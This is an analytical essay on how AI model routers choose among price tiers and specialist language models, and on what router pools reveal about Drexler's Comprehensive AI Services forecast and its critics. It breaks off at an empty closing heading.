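# Price tiers and task specialties in AI model routing, as evidence about specialized AI services

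## How routers work, and two ways in which models can differ

A model router is software that chooses which AI model answers each request. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and write text in reply. Their makers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) count more than 650 models on the market in December 2025, up from about 250 in January. Most commercial systems still send every request to a single model chosen in advance, according to Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*. A router instead chooses a model for each request, with the aim of lowering the bill or getting a better answer.

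### One request, three tiers

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a router as a function that takes a request and returns the name of one model from a fixed pool. Most routers estimate each model's chance of answering correctly and choose the model with the highest estimate, after a deduction for price if the operator wants one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models, which their makers trained independently of it and of each other. This distinguishes routing from a "mixture of experts", in which one model sends each token to some of its own internal parts, a step that is not visible outside the model or billed separately.

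Elbakoury and colleagues work through a pool with three levels. The prices are hypothetical but close to what providers charged in September 2026. The cost column is for a 600-token request and a 400-token answer.

| Level | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0006 |
| Mid | $2 / $12 | $0.006 |
| Frontier | $5 / $30 | $0.015 |

Suppose a tenant pastes in part of a lease and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The request goes first to a classifier, here a small language model instructed to label it easy, medium or hard. This step costs about $0.00007. If the label is "easy", the small model answers, and the whole exchange costs less than a tenth of a cent. The frontier model answers requests labeled "hard", for about a cent and a half.

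Many operators would bypass the classifier for this request and apply a fixed rule that sends legal, medical and financial questions to the strongest model, because a wrong answer there does more damage. The router then identifies the tenant's question as legal but uses that information only to pick a bigger model, and the pool contains no legal model.

A cascade instead sends the question to the small model first and runs an automatic check on the answer. If the check rejects it, the question goes to the mid-level model and, after another rejection, to the frontier model. An easy question costs almost nothing this way, but a hard one costs about 2.2 cents, more than sending it straight to the frontier model, because the operator pays for every failed attempt. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a router can pick any model in the pool but cannot switch models after seeing the answer, while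 an ordinary cascade can switch but has to try the models in a set order.

At two million such requests a month, sending them all to the frontier model costs $30,000. If 90% of requests end at the small model, 8% at the mid-level one and 2% at the top, the router cuts the bill to $2,772 and the cascade to $3,066. Elbakoury and colleagues assumed that split rather than observing it. The cascade's saving also depends on a very cheap check. If a mid-level model judged every answer, the bill would fall by a factor of only 1.9 instead of nearly ten.

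### Tiers, specialists and commodities

All three models in that example are general models, meaning that their maker trains and sells them for any task. A price tier is one of several levels at which general models are sold, with higher prices buying more overall capability or more effort (the amount of computation a model spends on an answer). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells its models in such tiers. A million tokens of input cost $10 for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $1 for GPT-6.1 Terra and ten cents for GPT-6 Luna, and output costs five times as much as input in every tier. *Claude models explained*, a buyer's guide from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, says that Anthropic's model classes "don't specialize in one type of work". They differ in how hard a problem they can handle, and in price and speed. A seller has some reason to present every model as good at everything, but Anthropic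 also passes up an easy sales pitch by not recommending one class for finance and another for science.

The guide also warns that the price per token is different from the total cost of a job. A stronger model at a low effort setting may finish in fewer steps and cost less than a small model, so the price tiers overlap somewhat in practice.

A specialist model is one that its maker has trained, or trained further, to handle one field or kind of task better or more cheaply than a general model does. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of examples from the task, such as radiology reports or a company's own support tickets. A model sold as specialized may not fit this definition. OpenAI's *Flagship models* has a separate price table for specialized models, with entries for cybersecurity, the life sciences and law. But the law version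 of GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as plain GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI lists it under "legal model configurations", so it may well be the general model with different settings.

Economists call the difference between tiers vertical and the difference between specialists horizontal. Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, gives the textbook test. Two products offered at the same price differ vertically if every buyer would choose the same one, and horizontally if buyers would split between them. A coat's durability is mostly a vertical matter, since buyers all want a coat that lasts, while its style is mostly a horizontal one. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, applies the terms to AI models, and *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) uses language models as an example of a product that typically comes in vertically differentiated versions.

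A hospital's software team and its doctors can want different AI models, and even one person can want one model for code and another for a diagnosis. It therefore makes sense to call models horizontally different when their ranking depends on the task, as well as when it depends on the customer.

A commodity is a good whose suppliers are such close substitutes that buyers choose mainly on price. Petrol has both tiers and commodities. Regular and premium are tiers because they differ in quality, and regular is a commodity because two stations on the same road sell nearly the same product. A market can also have either without the other. For example, an airline with no rival on a route still sells economy and business class.

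To tell whether any model on a router's menu is a commodity, one has to compare sellers within a price level, because the existence of three price levels is not evidence that any of them is. If the models within a level were undifferentiated, Fradkin notes, competition would push their prices down to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, look like good candidates. Demirer and colleagues find them on sale from more than 20 hosting companies at once, which sell the same model with differences in speed and reliability. Choosing among these hosts is shopping for a better price on one product, which is not model routing in the sense used here, even if the same software does both.

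The evidence is harder to interpret at the top of the market. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. We would expect identical prices if the models were close substitutes, but also if the two firms read each other's price lists while each kept customers who would not switch.

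### Two pools

A small example shows why the two kinds of difference matter for routing. Half the requests are about coding and half are about medicine. There are two pools of two models each, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Coding | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A, large model | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pool A, small model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Pool B, coding model | 90 | 60 | 75 |
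| Pool B, medical model | 60 | 90 | 75 |

The fair baseline for a router is the model with the highest average score in the pool, used for every request. In pool A that is the large model, at 90%. A router that recognized the field of every request without error would send both coding and medicine to the large model and score 90%, no better than the baseline. In pool B, either model alone scores 75%, and the same router would score 90% by sending each field to the model that is better at it.

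The gain comes from one particular part of the scores, and some simple arithmetic isolates it. Any score in the table is the sum of four numbers:

score = overall mean + model effect + task effect + interaction

The overall mean is the average of all four scores in the pool. A model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below that mean, and a task effect is the same measure for a task. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the mean and both effects. In pool A the mean is 80 and the model effects are plus 10 for the large model and minus 10 for the small one. These account for every score exactly, so the interactions are all zero and the pool is purely vertical. In pool B, which is purely horizontal, the mean is 75 and both model effects are zero. The coding model's 90 on coding is 75 plus an interaction of 15, and its 60 on medicine is 75 minus 15.

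The task effects are zero in both pools, but nonzero ones would not change which model a router should choose, because a task effect shifts every model's score by the same amount. If medicine were harder and every medicine score in pool A were ten points lower, the large model would still be the right choice for both fields.

Routing by field can improve accuracy only if the interaction is large enough. If the large model in pool A instead scored 95 on coding and 85 on medicine, and the small one 65 and 75, there would be an interaction of plus and minus 5, but the large model would still win both fields. With two models and two equally common tasks, the ranking flips only when the interaction is bigger than the model effect. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that this can happen in practice, for instance when a small model fine-tuned for a narrow domain beats a frontier model there while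 losing to it on average. The pool A example can't show how often this happens, which has to be measured.

### Saving money without specialists

A router is still useful in Pool A because some requests are harder than others, which the table doesn't show. Suppose that in each field half the requests are easy and half are hard. Both models score 95% on the easy half. On the hard half, the large model scores 85% and the small one 45%. The averages in both coding and medicine are still 90% for the large model and 70% for the small one.

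A router that distinguishes easy requests from hard ones sends the easy half to the small model and the rest to the large one. It scores 90%, the same as the large model alone. At the small and frontier prices from the earlier example, the average request costs $0.0078 instead of $0.015, a saving of nearly half, even though neither model is better at one field than at the other.

When the tasks are "easy" and "hard", the four-part sum has an interaction of plus and minus 10. This is just large enough to cancel the model effect on easy requests, so the models tie on them. The small model isn't better at either task, so nobody would have a reason to use it at equal prices, and the difference between the models is still vertical. A nonzero interaction therefore doesn't prove that models specialize by field. That depends on how the tasks were sorted and whether the ranking reverses.

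How much a router saves depends on two quantities. If the large model costs ρ times as much per request as the small one, and the router sends a share φ of requests to the large one, Elbakoury and colleagues show that the bill shrinks by a factor of

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

When ρ is 25, sending half the traffic to the large model gives a factor of 1.9, and sending 5% gives 11.4. The factor can never exceed ρ, and the formula has no term for specialty by field.

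The saving depends on the router recognizing the easy requests. Suppose the small model is right 90% of the time and the large one 99%, but the router can't tell which requests are easy. To reach 98% accuracy, it has to send about 89% of requests, chosen at random, to the large model, and the saving shrinks to roughly a tenth of the bill. Current routers have this weakness. Lu and colleagues find that they mostly learn which models are strong overall.

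A cascade avoids part of the problem by checking one model's answer before deciding whether to use another. Elbakoury and colleagues tested one on 1,319 school-level mathematics word problems. GPT-6 Luna answered each problem first, a separate call to Luna rated the answer from 0 to 100, and problems with low-rated answers went to GPT-6.1 Sol. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right. Sol alone got 97.88% and cost 2.19 times as much. Every problem came from the same narrow field, so specialty by field cannot explain the saving. The problems passed on to Sol were also harder for Sol, which got 94.12% of them right, as one would expect if difficulty is largely common to both models. This was one test with one pair of models, both of which already scored close to 100%.

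Cascades can beat the best single model even when no model specializes by field. Suppose two models are each right half the time, with independent errors, and a perfect check shows whether the first model's answer is right. The first model answers half the questions correctly, and the second gets half of the rest, so the cascade is right 75% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from the check. Perfect checks are rare, but the example shows that a gain over the best single model isn't always evidence of specialization.

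Routing by field and routing by difficulty are easy to confuse from the outside, because the kind of task is one of the usual clues to difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues list translation and formatting as typically light work, and debugging and mathematical proof as heavy. A router that sends translation to a small model and debugging to a large one looks as if it is matching fields to specialists, but it may only be matching easy work to cheap models. The topic alone also doesn't settle how difficult a request is. A customer's message about billing might need a routine lookup or the resolution of a long dispute, so most working systems use one signal for the topic and another for the difficulty.

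Moslem and Kelleher's survey includes designs of both sorts and some in between. Arch-Router lets users write rules by field, such as sending legal summaries to one model and code to another. UniRoute groups similar requests and sends each group to the model with the lowest average error after adjusting for cost. These groups may well match topics, but a cheap general model can be chosen for a group on price alone. The equal-price test helps in such cases. If the cheaper model would lose its share of the work once both models cost the same, the router was sorting by difficulty or price. If it would keep that work because its answers are better, it has a specialty.

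In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler predicted that advanced AI would take the form of a growing set of task-focused services rather than one unified agent. This account is called Comprehensive AI Services, or the AI services model for short. Routers that choose mostly among price tiers may be evidence for or against that prediction, or they may instead show that general models have become interchangeable goods sold at several prices.

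## The view that services matter, not the models behind them

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI services to spread until they covered nearly every task, including developing new services. Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from what AI was already doing. Companies offered translation, speech recognition and internet search as separate services. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single machine that has something like a mind, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable.

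Drexler defines a service as a task performed to serve a client. The client can be a person or another program, so a service that transcribes and translates a phone call may be the client of a speech recognizer. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers separate what a component does from how it does it. For example, someone who calls a sorting routine needs to know its inputs and outputs but can ignore its code. Drexler applies this approach to AI by starting from a behavior and asking what could produce it, whereas others start from a system and ask how it will behave.

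Taken strictly, this view makes the choice of model a detail, since a model trained only to translate and a general model can both provide translation. Drexler argues that a translator would do better with a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, so a service with a narrow task may need a system with very broad knowledge. But he also has expectations about the systems behind the services. He writes that services as different as theorem proving and aircraft design "will or readily could be" built as largely distinct systems, which leaves open whether he is predicting separate systems or only saying that they are readily feasible.

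### Why broad systems should coordinate narrower ones

The case for distinct systems starts from human organizations. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering separately and in parallel, which works because a chemist needs little accountancy to learn chemistry. Drexler calls these fields loosely coupled, and thinks that machines should learn them through loosely coupled processes too. Work can be divided in the same way. The manager of a chemical plant has to coordinate chemists, accountants and engineers, but needs only a small part of what each of them knows. A single system that did everything would have to reproduce this division of labor internally, where nobody could inspect it.

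From this he infers that effort spent on making one system more general should have diminishing returns as the system approaches the full range of human knowledge. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson reads the report as an argument about the "lumpiness" of tasks, which is roughly whether work comes in big indivisible blocks or in small pieces that different systems can handle.

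The analogy with people is weaker than it looks. Drexler acknowledges that humans have to specialize partly because they learn slowly, and says that similar considerations apply to machines. But a single training run, spread over thousands of chips, can teach one model both chemistry and accountancy, so learning in parallel doesn't require separate learners. Loose coupling between two fields also shows only that little is lost by separating them, since knowing chemistry needn't make a model worse at accountancy. The remaining reason to separate them is cost, because a model large enough to cover both fields costs more to run, even on a question about tax.

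Drexler's best example from machine learning is a mixture-of-experts translation system from 2017. It had thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them. The design increased the model's capacity by up to a thousand times with little extra computation per sentence. This is good evidence that a division of labor helps. But the labor was divided inside one model, which suggests that a general model can get much of the benefit of specialization without separate specialists.

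### Tiles in a space of tasks

If many services exist, something has to match each request to the right one. Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile covering a region of that space. Broader services are larger tiles, and a gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has developed yet. He offers this mainly as a way to think about AI, but also as a mechanism that engineers might build.

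The mechanism relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network computes for an item in such a way that similar items get similar lists. Developers would train the embeddings of tasks and services together, using records of how well each service performs on each task, until closeness predicts performance. The system then stores one list for every service, called its key. When a request comes in, the system computes a list for the request, called the query, and looks for the nearest key. A common measure of nearness, once every list is scaled to length one, is

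similarity = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

where the q's are the numbers in the query and the k's those in the key. A result of 1 means a perfect match, and unrelated items score around zero.

The tenant's question about the deposit is again the example, this time with invented lists of three numbers. The first number stands for law, the second for medicine, and the third is positive for small, fast models and negative for large, slow ones. The query is (0.8, 0, 0.6) if the tenant wants a quick answer and (0.8, 0, −0.6) if the tenant wants a careful one.

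| Service | Key | Match, quick answer | Match, careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small legal model | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Large legal model | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 | 1 |
| Small medical model | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | −0.48 |

The quick legal question goes to the small legal model and the careful one to the large legal model, which seems right. But if the small legal model were offline, the quick question would go to the small medical model, because under a single measure of distance, a match on speed can outweigh a mismatch in field. Drexler allows for further selection criteria that distance captures badly, and an obvious one to add would be a fixed rule that the model's field must match the question's.

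The third number in the example follows Drexler's list of what an embedding should encode. The list starts with the nature of the task, such as vision or language, then covers the field and the kind of output, and ends with further conditions, including "large model or small? low or high latency?" (latency is the delay before an answer arrives). Price isn't on the list, but it is closely related to size and latency. Drexler's 2019 account therefore already allowed for choosing by cost, and a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model doesn't contradict it.

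Now suppose that the only services are general models that differ in strength and speed but not by field, as in pool A earlier. Their keys have the same numbers for law and medicine, so only the third number affects which model is nearest, and the mechanism becomes a price-tier router. The matching method is thus compatible with either kind of pool. The picture of tiles even permits a single tile that covers everything. Most of the prediction depends on the separate argument about diminishing returns, which is against such a tile.

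### Where the picture goes beyond a router

Some routers, such as UniRoute, which groups similar requests, already work in nearly the way Drexler describes, but on a much smaller scale. Drexler cites a search method that finds the hundred nearest items among more than ten million in milliseconds on a single processor, while the whole market offered only hundreds of models at the end of 2025.

Routers also differ from Drexler's picture in how they handle gaps. A router with no suitable model in its pool has to use the least bad one. In Drexler's picture, a task that no existing service covers goes to a second layer of systems, which can train a new service on demand. This is slow and expensive the first time, but fine-tuning can start from an existing service for a similar task. Behind that layer he imagines a third, made up of AI research systems that search for new designs and training methods.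 He thinks this makes broadening any single model less urgent, since the services provide coverage together.

Drexler also expected systems to combine matching tasks to services on the fly with matching that developers fix at design time. For example, the maker of a dictation app knows that every input will be speech, so it can build in one speech recognizer. No software then chooses a model for each request, but in Drexler's terms the maker has still matched a task to a service.

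Routers are incomplete evidence about specialized services, because a developer who knows in advance what kind of work will arrive can send it straight to a specialist without a router. Such steady, uniform work is probably also where specialists are most useful. Routers are more useful for mixed traffic, where the next request could be about anything. A router's pool could therefore consist entirely of general models even if specialists handle many of the requests elsewhere in the same product. Evidence on deployed systems is needed to tell whether real products work this way.

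### What changed in 2023

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. Four years later, with GPT-4 in use, Drexler reviewed the report section by section and wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single general technology was translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions. He conceded that language models had weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that a single broad system would be more complex to build than a set of services. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticized the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

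Drexler still saw value in specialization. Developers were adapting general models to particular tasks, which he thought made the models perform better, cost less and behave more reliably. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier. For example, a hospital that wants a model for radiology reports can start from one that can already process English text.

His examples of adaptation include both fine-tuning and prompts, the written instructions that set a model's context. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while a prompt does not. Given different prompts, the same general model can review contracts or tutor children. If prompting counts as specialization, a specialized service no longer needs a specialized model, and the prediction becomes much easier to satisfy.

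He also revised the picture of tiles. Fairly stable patterns in which some systems delegate to others now seemed to him closer to current practice than a flat collection of services matched to tasks on the fly. He made a new forecast that the leading general-purpose language models would very likely use several models, even for language tasks.

### Two claims, and what a router pool can test

The revision separates two claims that were easy to hold together in 2019. The services claim is that AI reaches people as task-focused services, and that broad ability comes from coordinating them. The narrow-model claim is that the models behind those services are mostly specialists. A company that uses one general model with three sets of instructions to offer translation, tutoring and tax advice fits the services claim but contradicts the narrow-model claim.

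Router pools can provide evidence only about the narrow-model claim, because they show which models compete for the work. If specialists kept a large share of requests in their own fields even when every model cost the same, that would strongly support the claim. A pool of general models in price tiers would be weaker evidence against it, because developers may have connected the specialists elsewhere. The contents of the pool don't affect the services claim, because the client gets a task done whichever model the router picks.

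It is unclear whether any evidence could bear on the services claim. One giant model behind a website provides services, and so do ten thousand small ones. Nearly everything an AI company sells is a task performed for a client. Drexler writes that his picture differs from the familiar one of artificial general intelligence "chiefly in terminology, concreteness", and in dropping the assumption that general intelligence has to be a single agent. He also presents the AI services model partly as advice to developers on how to build AI safely, and advice can't turn out false the way a forecast can.

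I think the objection succeeds against the broad wording, but part of the services claim can still be tested. Drexler notes that an autonomous system might act for ends that serve no client, so not every action performs a service. The claim would be wrong if persistent agents with their own aims came to do most of the important work. He also predicted that very capable and increasingly general services would arrive before advanced general agents. A router's price tiers don't help test these predictions about goals and timing, because a router could just as well choose among agents.

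Some of Drexler's later essays make less definite claims. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes the state of the art as a pool of resources and sees no sign of it condensing into a single entity. A critic can reply that millions of running copies of a few general models are many AIs only in a trivial sense. His retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World* reports that systems with multiple components have become dominant and that his framework anticipated this direction, but it also disclaims making predictions. These two positions are in tension, because if the framework gets credit when events agree with it, it should be possible to say which events would have counted against it.

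In *The Resource Frame* (revised in January 2026), Drexler makes a weaker claim, that there are some ways to build capable AI systems that stay bounded and steerable. He needs no more than that to answer those who think that any sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent. This is a reasonable standard for an argument about what engineers could build, but no observation of the market could refute the claim, and it is little help in predicting what they will build.

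The same essay describes modern AI as increasingly made up of "compound" systems, in which several models each specialize in a function. But the term, which Drexler takes from the Berkeley AI Research group, also covers search tools and ordinary code, so one general model connected to a search engine and a calculator can count as one. The spread of such systems is therefore weak evidence for narrow models.

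### The narrow-model claim restated

The narrow-model claim could turn out to be false, and Drexler has again endorsed a version of it. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) bases the claim on training costs. The cost of training a model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. The most efficient amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or for 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many. Each smaller model is also far cheaper to run.

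The more knowledge the small models have to duplicate, the weaker this argument is. Drexler describes human knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialized fields, and a specialist presumably needs much of that core as well as its own field. Suppose the core takes up 40 billion parameters. Each 50-billion-parameter specialist then has 10 billion left for its field, so a hundred of them hold 1,040 billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge, about twice as much as the big model rather than ten times as much. The 5-billion-parameter models are too small to hold the core. If the core takes up only 5 billion, the hundred specialists hold nine times as much as the big model. The strength of the argument depends heavily on the size of the core, which nobody has measured.

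Data is another problem. If each of the hundred models trains on a tenth as much text as the big one, together they need ten times as much. They can share some general text, but the rest has to come from the specialized fields.

Drexler agrees that computing power was never the only obstacle. Training a good specialist model takes people who can choose the data and judge the results, and they mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. AI companies concentrated on skills that their own staff could evaluate, above all programming. Coordinating specialist models was also expensive. Making general models bigger was easier, and he grants that training them on everything at once proved "unexpectedly powerful".

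By June 2025 he thought these barriers were dissolving. He expected AI assistants to guide a cardiologist through preparing the data for a cardiology model, and large general models to increasingly direct the work of small specialist models. Being a generalist would then be one specialty among others. If the barriers were coming down in mid-2025, specialist models should have gained noticeable ground by the end of 2026.

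The essay's evidence is mixed. Drexler's main example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of the software packages contain AI models, so Biomni is more an example of a general model using specialized resources than of specialist models replacing general ones. For the wider industry, he relies on an AI-written summary that he had not checked, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts.

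His figures on model size are more useful. The strongest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while he puts the best vision and speech-recognition models at about 2 billion or less and robot controllers at about 100 million or less. In those areas, small models built for one kind of task were still the best available. But they aren't alternatives to language models for answering a tenant's question about a deposit, so a router that chooses among language models has no reason to include them.

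## The view that general models absorb the specialists

Drexler's case for small specialist models is strongest if fields of knowledge have little in common. In 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services report with Drexler, doubted this. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, and Ngo thought that if AI services also need similar faculties, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient. For example, advising on leases and advising on taxes both take close reading, an eye for exceptions and clear writing, and two separate models would each have to learn these skills. A merged system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would also need no retraining for each one, and Ngo saw little reason to keep calling such a system a service.

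*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two general models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a small example of such a merger. Before answering, a chatbot has to decide whether a web search is needed, write the search queries and identify the field of the question. Companies usually give these tasks to a separate small model, which then has to read the whole conversation again. DeepSeek replaced the small model with its main model, which reuses the computation from its own reading of the conversation. Answers start sooner, and the company has one fewer model to maintain. Although the tasks were narrow and easy, they required the same compute-heavy reading of the conversation as the answer did.

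### Tasks that resist division

Ngo also argued that many tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing the critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding and writing would share that impression. He accepted that advanced AI might well have parts, but he expected a design to fail if people specified the parts and how they connect, because systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming hand-designed ones.

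OpenAI later ran something close to a test of this, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it built a system called o1-ioi by giving a general model extra training on code and adding a hand-built procedure for choosing submissions. OpenAI divided each problem into its subtasks, had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped programs that behaved alike and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. Random choice among the same programs would have scored about 156, so the procedure helped. OpenAI then gave the same problems, undivided, to o3, a newer general model. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal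 threshold of about 360. In training, it had learned to write a slow, simple program to check its fast one, which did part of the job of the hand-built procedure.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the procedure, because o3 had also received much more training. Developers still use hand-designed methods in these contests. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a general model without reinforcement learning on code (trial-and-error training with a reward for success) scored 304 olympiad points, and 502 after five rounds of a procedure for correcting its answers. Its developers then built a competition-specific model for the 2026 contest.

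Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. We can't learn from a router's menu how hard it is to make powerful services safe. To combine weak services, something has to divide the work among them and fit the results together, and Ngo expected this to take a broad understanding of the world. One reader replied that a service can have broad understanding, as a good translator does. That is true, but it means at least one component has to be general. Once a company has paid for that component, it may cost little to give it the rest of the work.

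Ngo's forecast was more favorable to services than his arguments were. He thought it plausible that narrow systems would first replace people in most difficult jobs and that general agents would overtake those systems later. For instance, a narrow system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law. But general language models arrived before narrow systems had spread to most difficult jobs.

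### A fixed cost that all tasks share

Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* adds an economic argument. In his example, which uses made-up figures, training a separate AI system for each task in the economy costs $1 trillion per task. The alternative is to train one general model for $999 billion, which developers can then adapt to any task for $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate training | One general model, adapted |
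|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The two approaches cost the same for a single task, but a second task costs a thousandth as much with the general model. Automation would then come all at once, contrary to Hanson's expectation, because almost no task would be worth automating until somebody had paid the $999 billion, and almost every task would be worth automating after that.

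The assumption that matters most is that a narrow system costs as much to train as a general one. If the general model costs F, adapting it costs a per task and a separate system costs c, the general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

n = F / (c − a)

With Barnett's figures, n is 1. Drexler's later argument about training costs implies that a specialist a tenth the size of the general model costs about a hundredth as much, or $10 billion. The general model then pays off only after 111 tasks. A whole economy has far more tasks than that, so the conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin. But if the specialists were a hundredth of the size and cost $100 million each, training one from scratch would cost less than the $1 billion adaptation, and the general model would never pay off.

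So whether general models absorb the specialists again depends on how much general knowledge a specialist needs. Barnett thought training specialists from scratch made sense with the budgets of 2018, but not once it required around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model that performed adequately.

A case from political science supports this. Researchers trained the language model ConfliBERT from the start on text about political conflict. According to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune* (2026), the best general model available to them then, BERT, had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. A recent successor, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion, about 600 times as many. A sample of the web that large includes plenty of reporting on wars and protests. The paper concludes that training a model on one field from the start is worth less as general models improve. It advises political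 scientists to fine-tune the latest general model instead, which in Barnett's terms means somebody else pays the $999 billion. The paper still expects general models to fall short in some fields.

Barnett concluded from the shared cost that few companies could afford to train the best general models, and that one whose models lagged the leader's by a factor of a hundred in scale would have practically no customers. Most important AIs would be modified versions of a few base models, so they could inherit the same faults. Specialization would survive mainly as a way to save on running costs. Running a general model on every request is expensive, so a company would fine-tune it for one task and then compress it as far as the quality of the work allowed. Translation might need only a small model, but an AI chief executive would probably benefit from being as general as possible, and narrowing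 it to save money would make no sense.

### From compression to price tiers

This argument does not fully match the menus that routers choose from, because compressing a model for translation produces a small translation model, while the small models in the cheaper price tiers are general-purpose.

Sharing fixed costs across customers can favor general models at smaller sizes too. A supplier could make one compressed model for translation, another for tax questions and a third for support tickets, but it would then have to train, test and update each of them. It could instead train one small general model to handle the easy requests from all its customers. A customer with a huge volume of identical work might still want its own model, but the supplier's standard products would be general models in several sizes.

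DeepSeek sells two general models, Pro and Flash, each with three effort settings. Customers can therefore choose among six combinations of price and quality, none of which is a specialist. Both models went through the same training process, Pro on 33 trillion tokens of text and Flash on 32 trillion. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

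DeepSeek compared Pro and Flash on 24 benchmarks before their final stage of training. Pro scored higher on all but two, both tests of school mathematics. The difference was therefore almost purely vertical, although its size varied a lot. On a test of reading and arithmetic the models scored 88.7 and 88.6, while on a test of factual recall Pro scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1. A small model has less room to store facts, and extra effort at answering time doesn't replace them. After the final training, Flash at its highest effort matched Pro on reasoning but not on knowledge or the hardest multi-step tasks. A router could therefore gain something by sending factual questions to Pro and reasoning problems to Flash, but only because Flash is cheaper.

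OpenAI's lineup follows the same pattern. On the page for its top-tier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI recommends it for reasoning, coding, computer use, research and writing documents, and lists five effort settings. The same model costs 30% less than the standard price on eligible requests if customers can wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% less if they can wait eight hours.

The more expensive tier isn't always better, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, lists GPT-5.4 Pro at twelve times the price of GPT-5.4. Pro did better on most of the tests that OpenAI reports for both, but on spreadsheet work for investment banking it scored 83.6%, while the cheaper model scored 87.3%.

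### Specialists inside the training process

GPT-5.4 is another good example of a general model absorbing a specialist. OpenAI had been selling a separate coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and folded its abilities into the main model, partly to simplify the choice between models. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the coding model on one software engineering test (57.7% against 56.8%) and much higher on office work across 44 occupations (83.0% against 70.9%). The coding model stayed ahead on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, with 77.3% against 75.1%.

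Some developers now produce specialists on purpose and merge them before release. DeepSeek starts from one base model and trains separate experts in mathematics, coding and other areas. It then combines more than ten of them by a method called on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, writes its own answers to practice questions. At each token, the training process compares the probabilities that the student gives to every possible next token with those of the experts, and adjusts the student to reduce

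L = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ expertᵢ)

Here D measures how far the student's probabilities are from one expert's, and is zero when they agree. The weight wᵢ reflects how important that expert is. Ideally the student comes to resemble the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) explains why developers train separate experts before merging them. Training one model by reinforcement learning on very different tasks at once can cause improvements on one kind of task to interfere with another. The developers of this scientific model therefore trained one expert in reasoning and one in carrying out multi-step tasks, then merged the two. This partly supports Drexler's case for learning loosely coupled fields separately, although the experts are merged before the product reaches customers.

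Merging can also lose some of the specialists' ability. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined specialists by calculation rather than further training. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist, and kept most but not all of each specialist's gain on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. A customer who needs only mathematics could therefore do slightly better with the mathematics specialist, if it were available to buy.

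### What the view predicts

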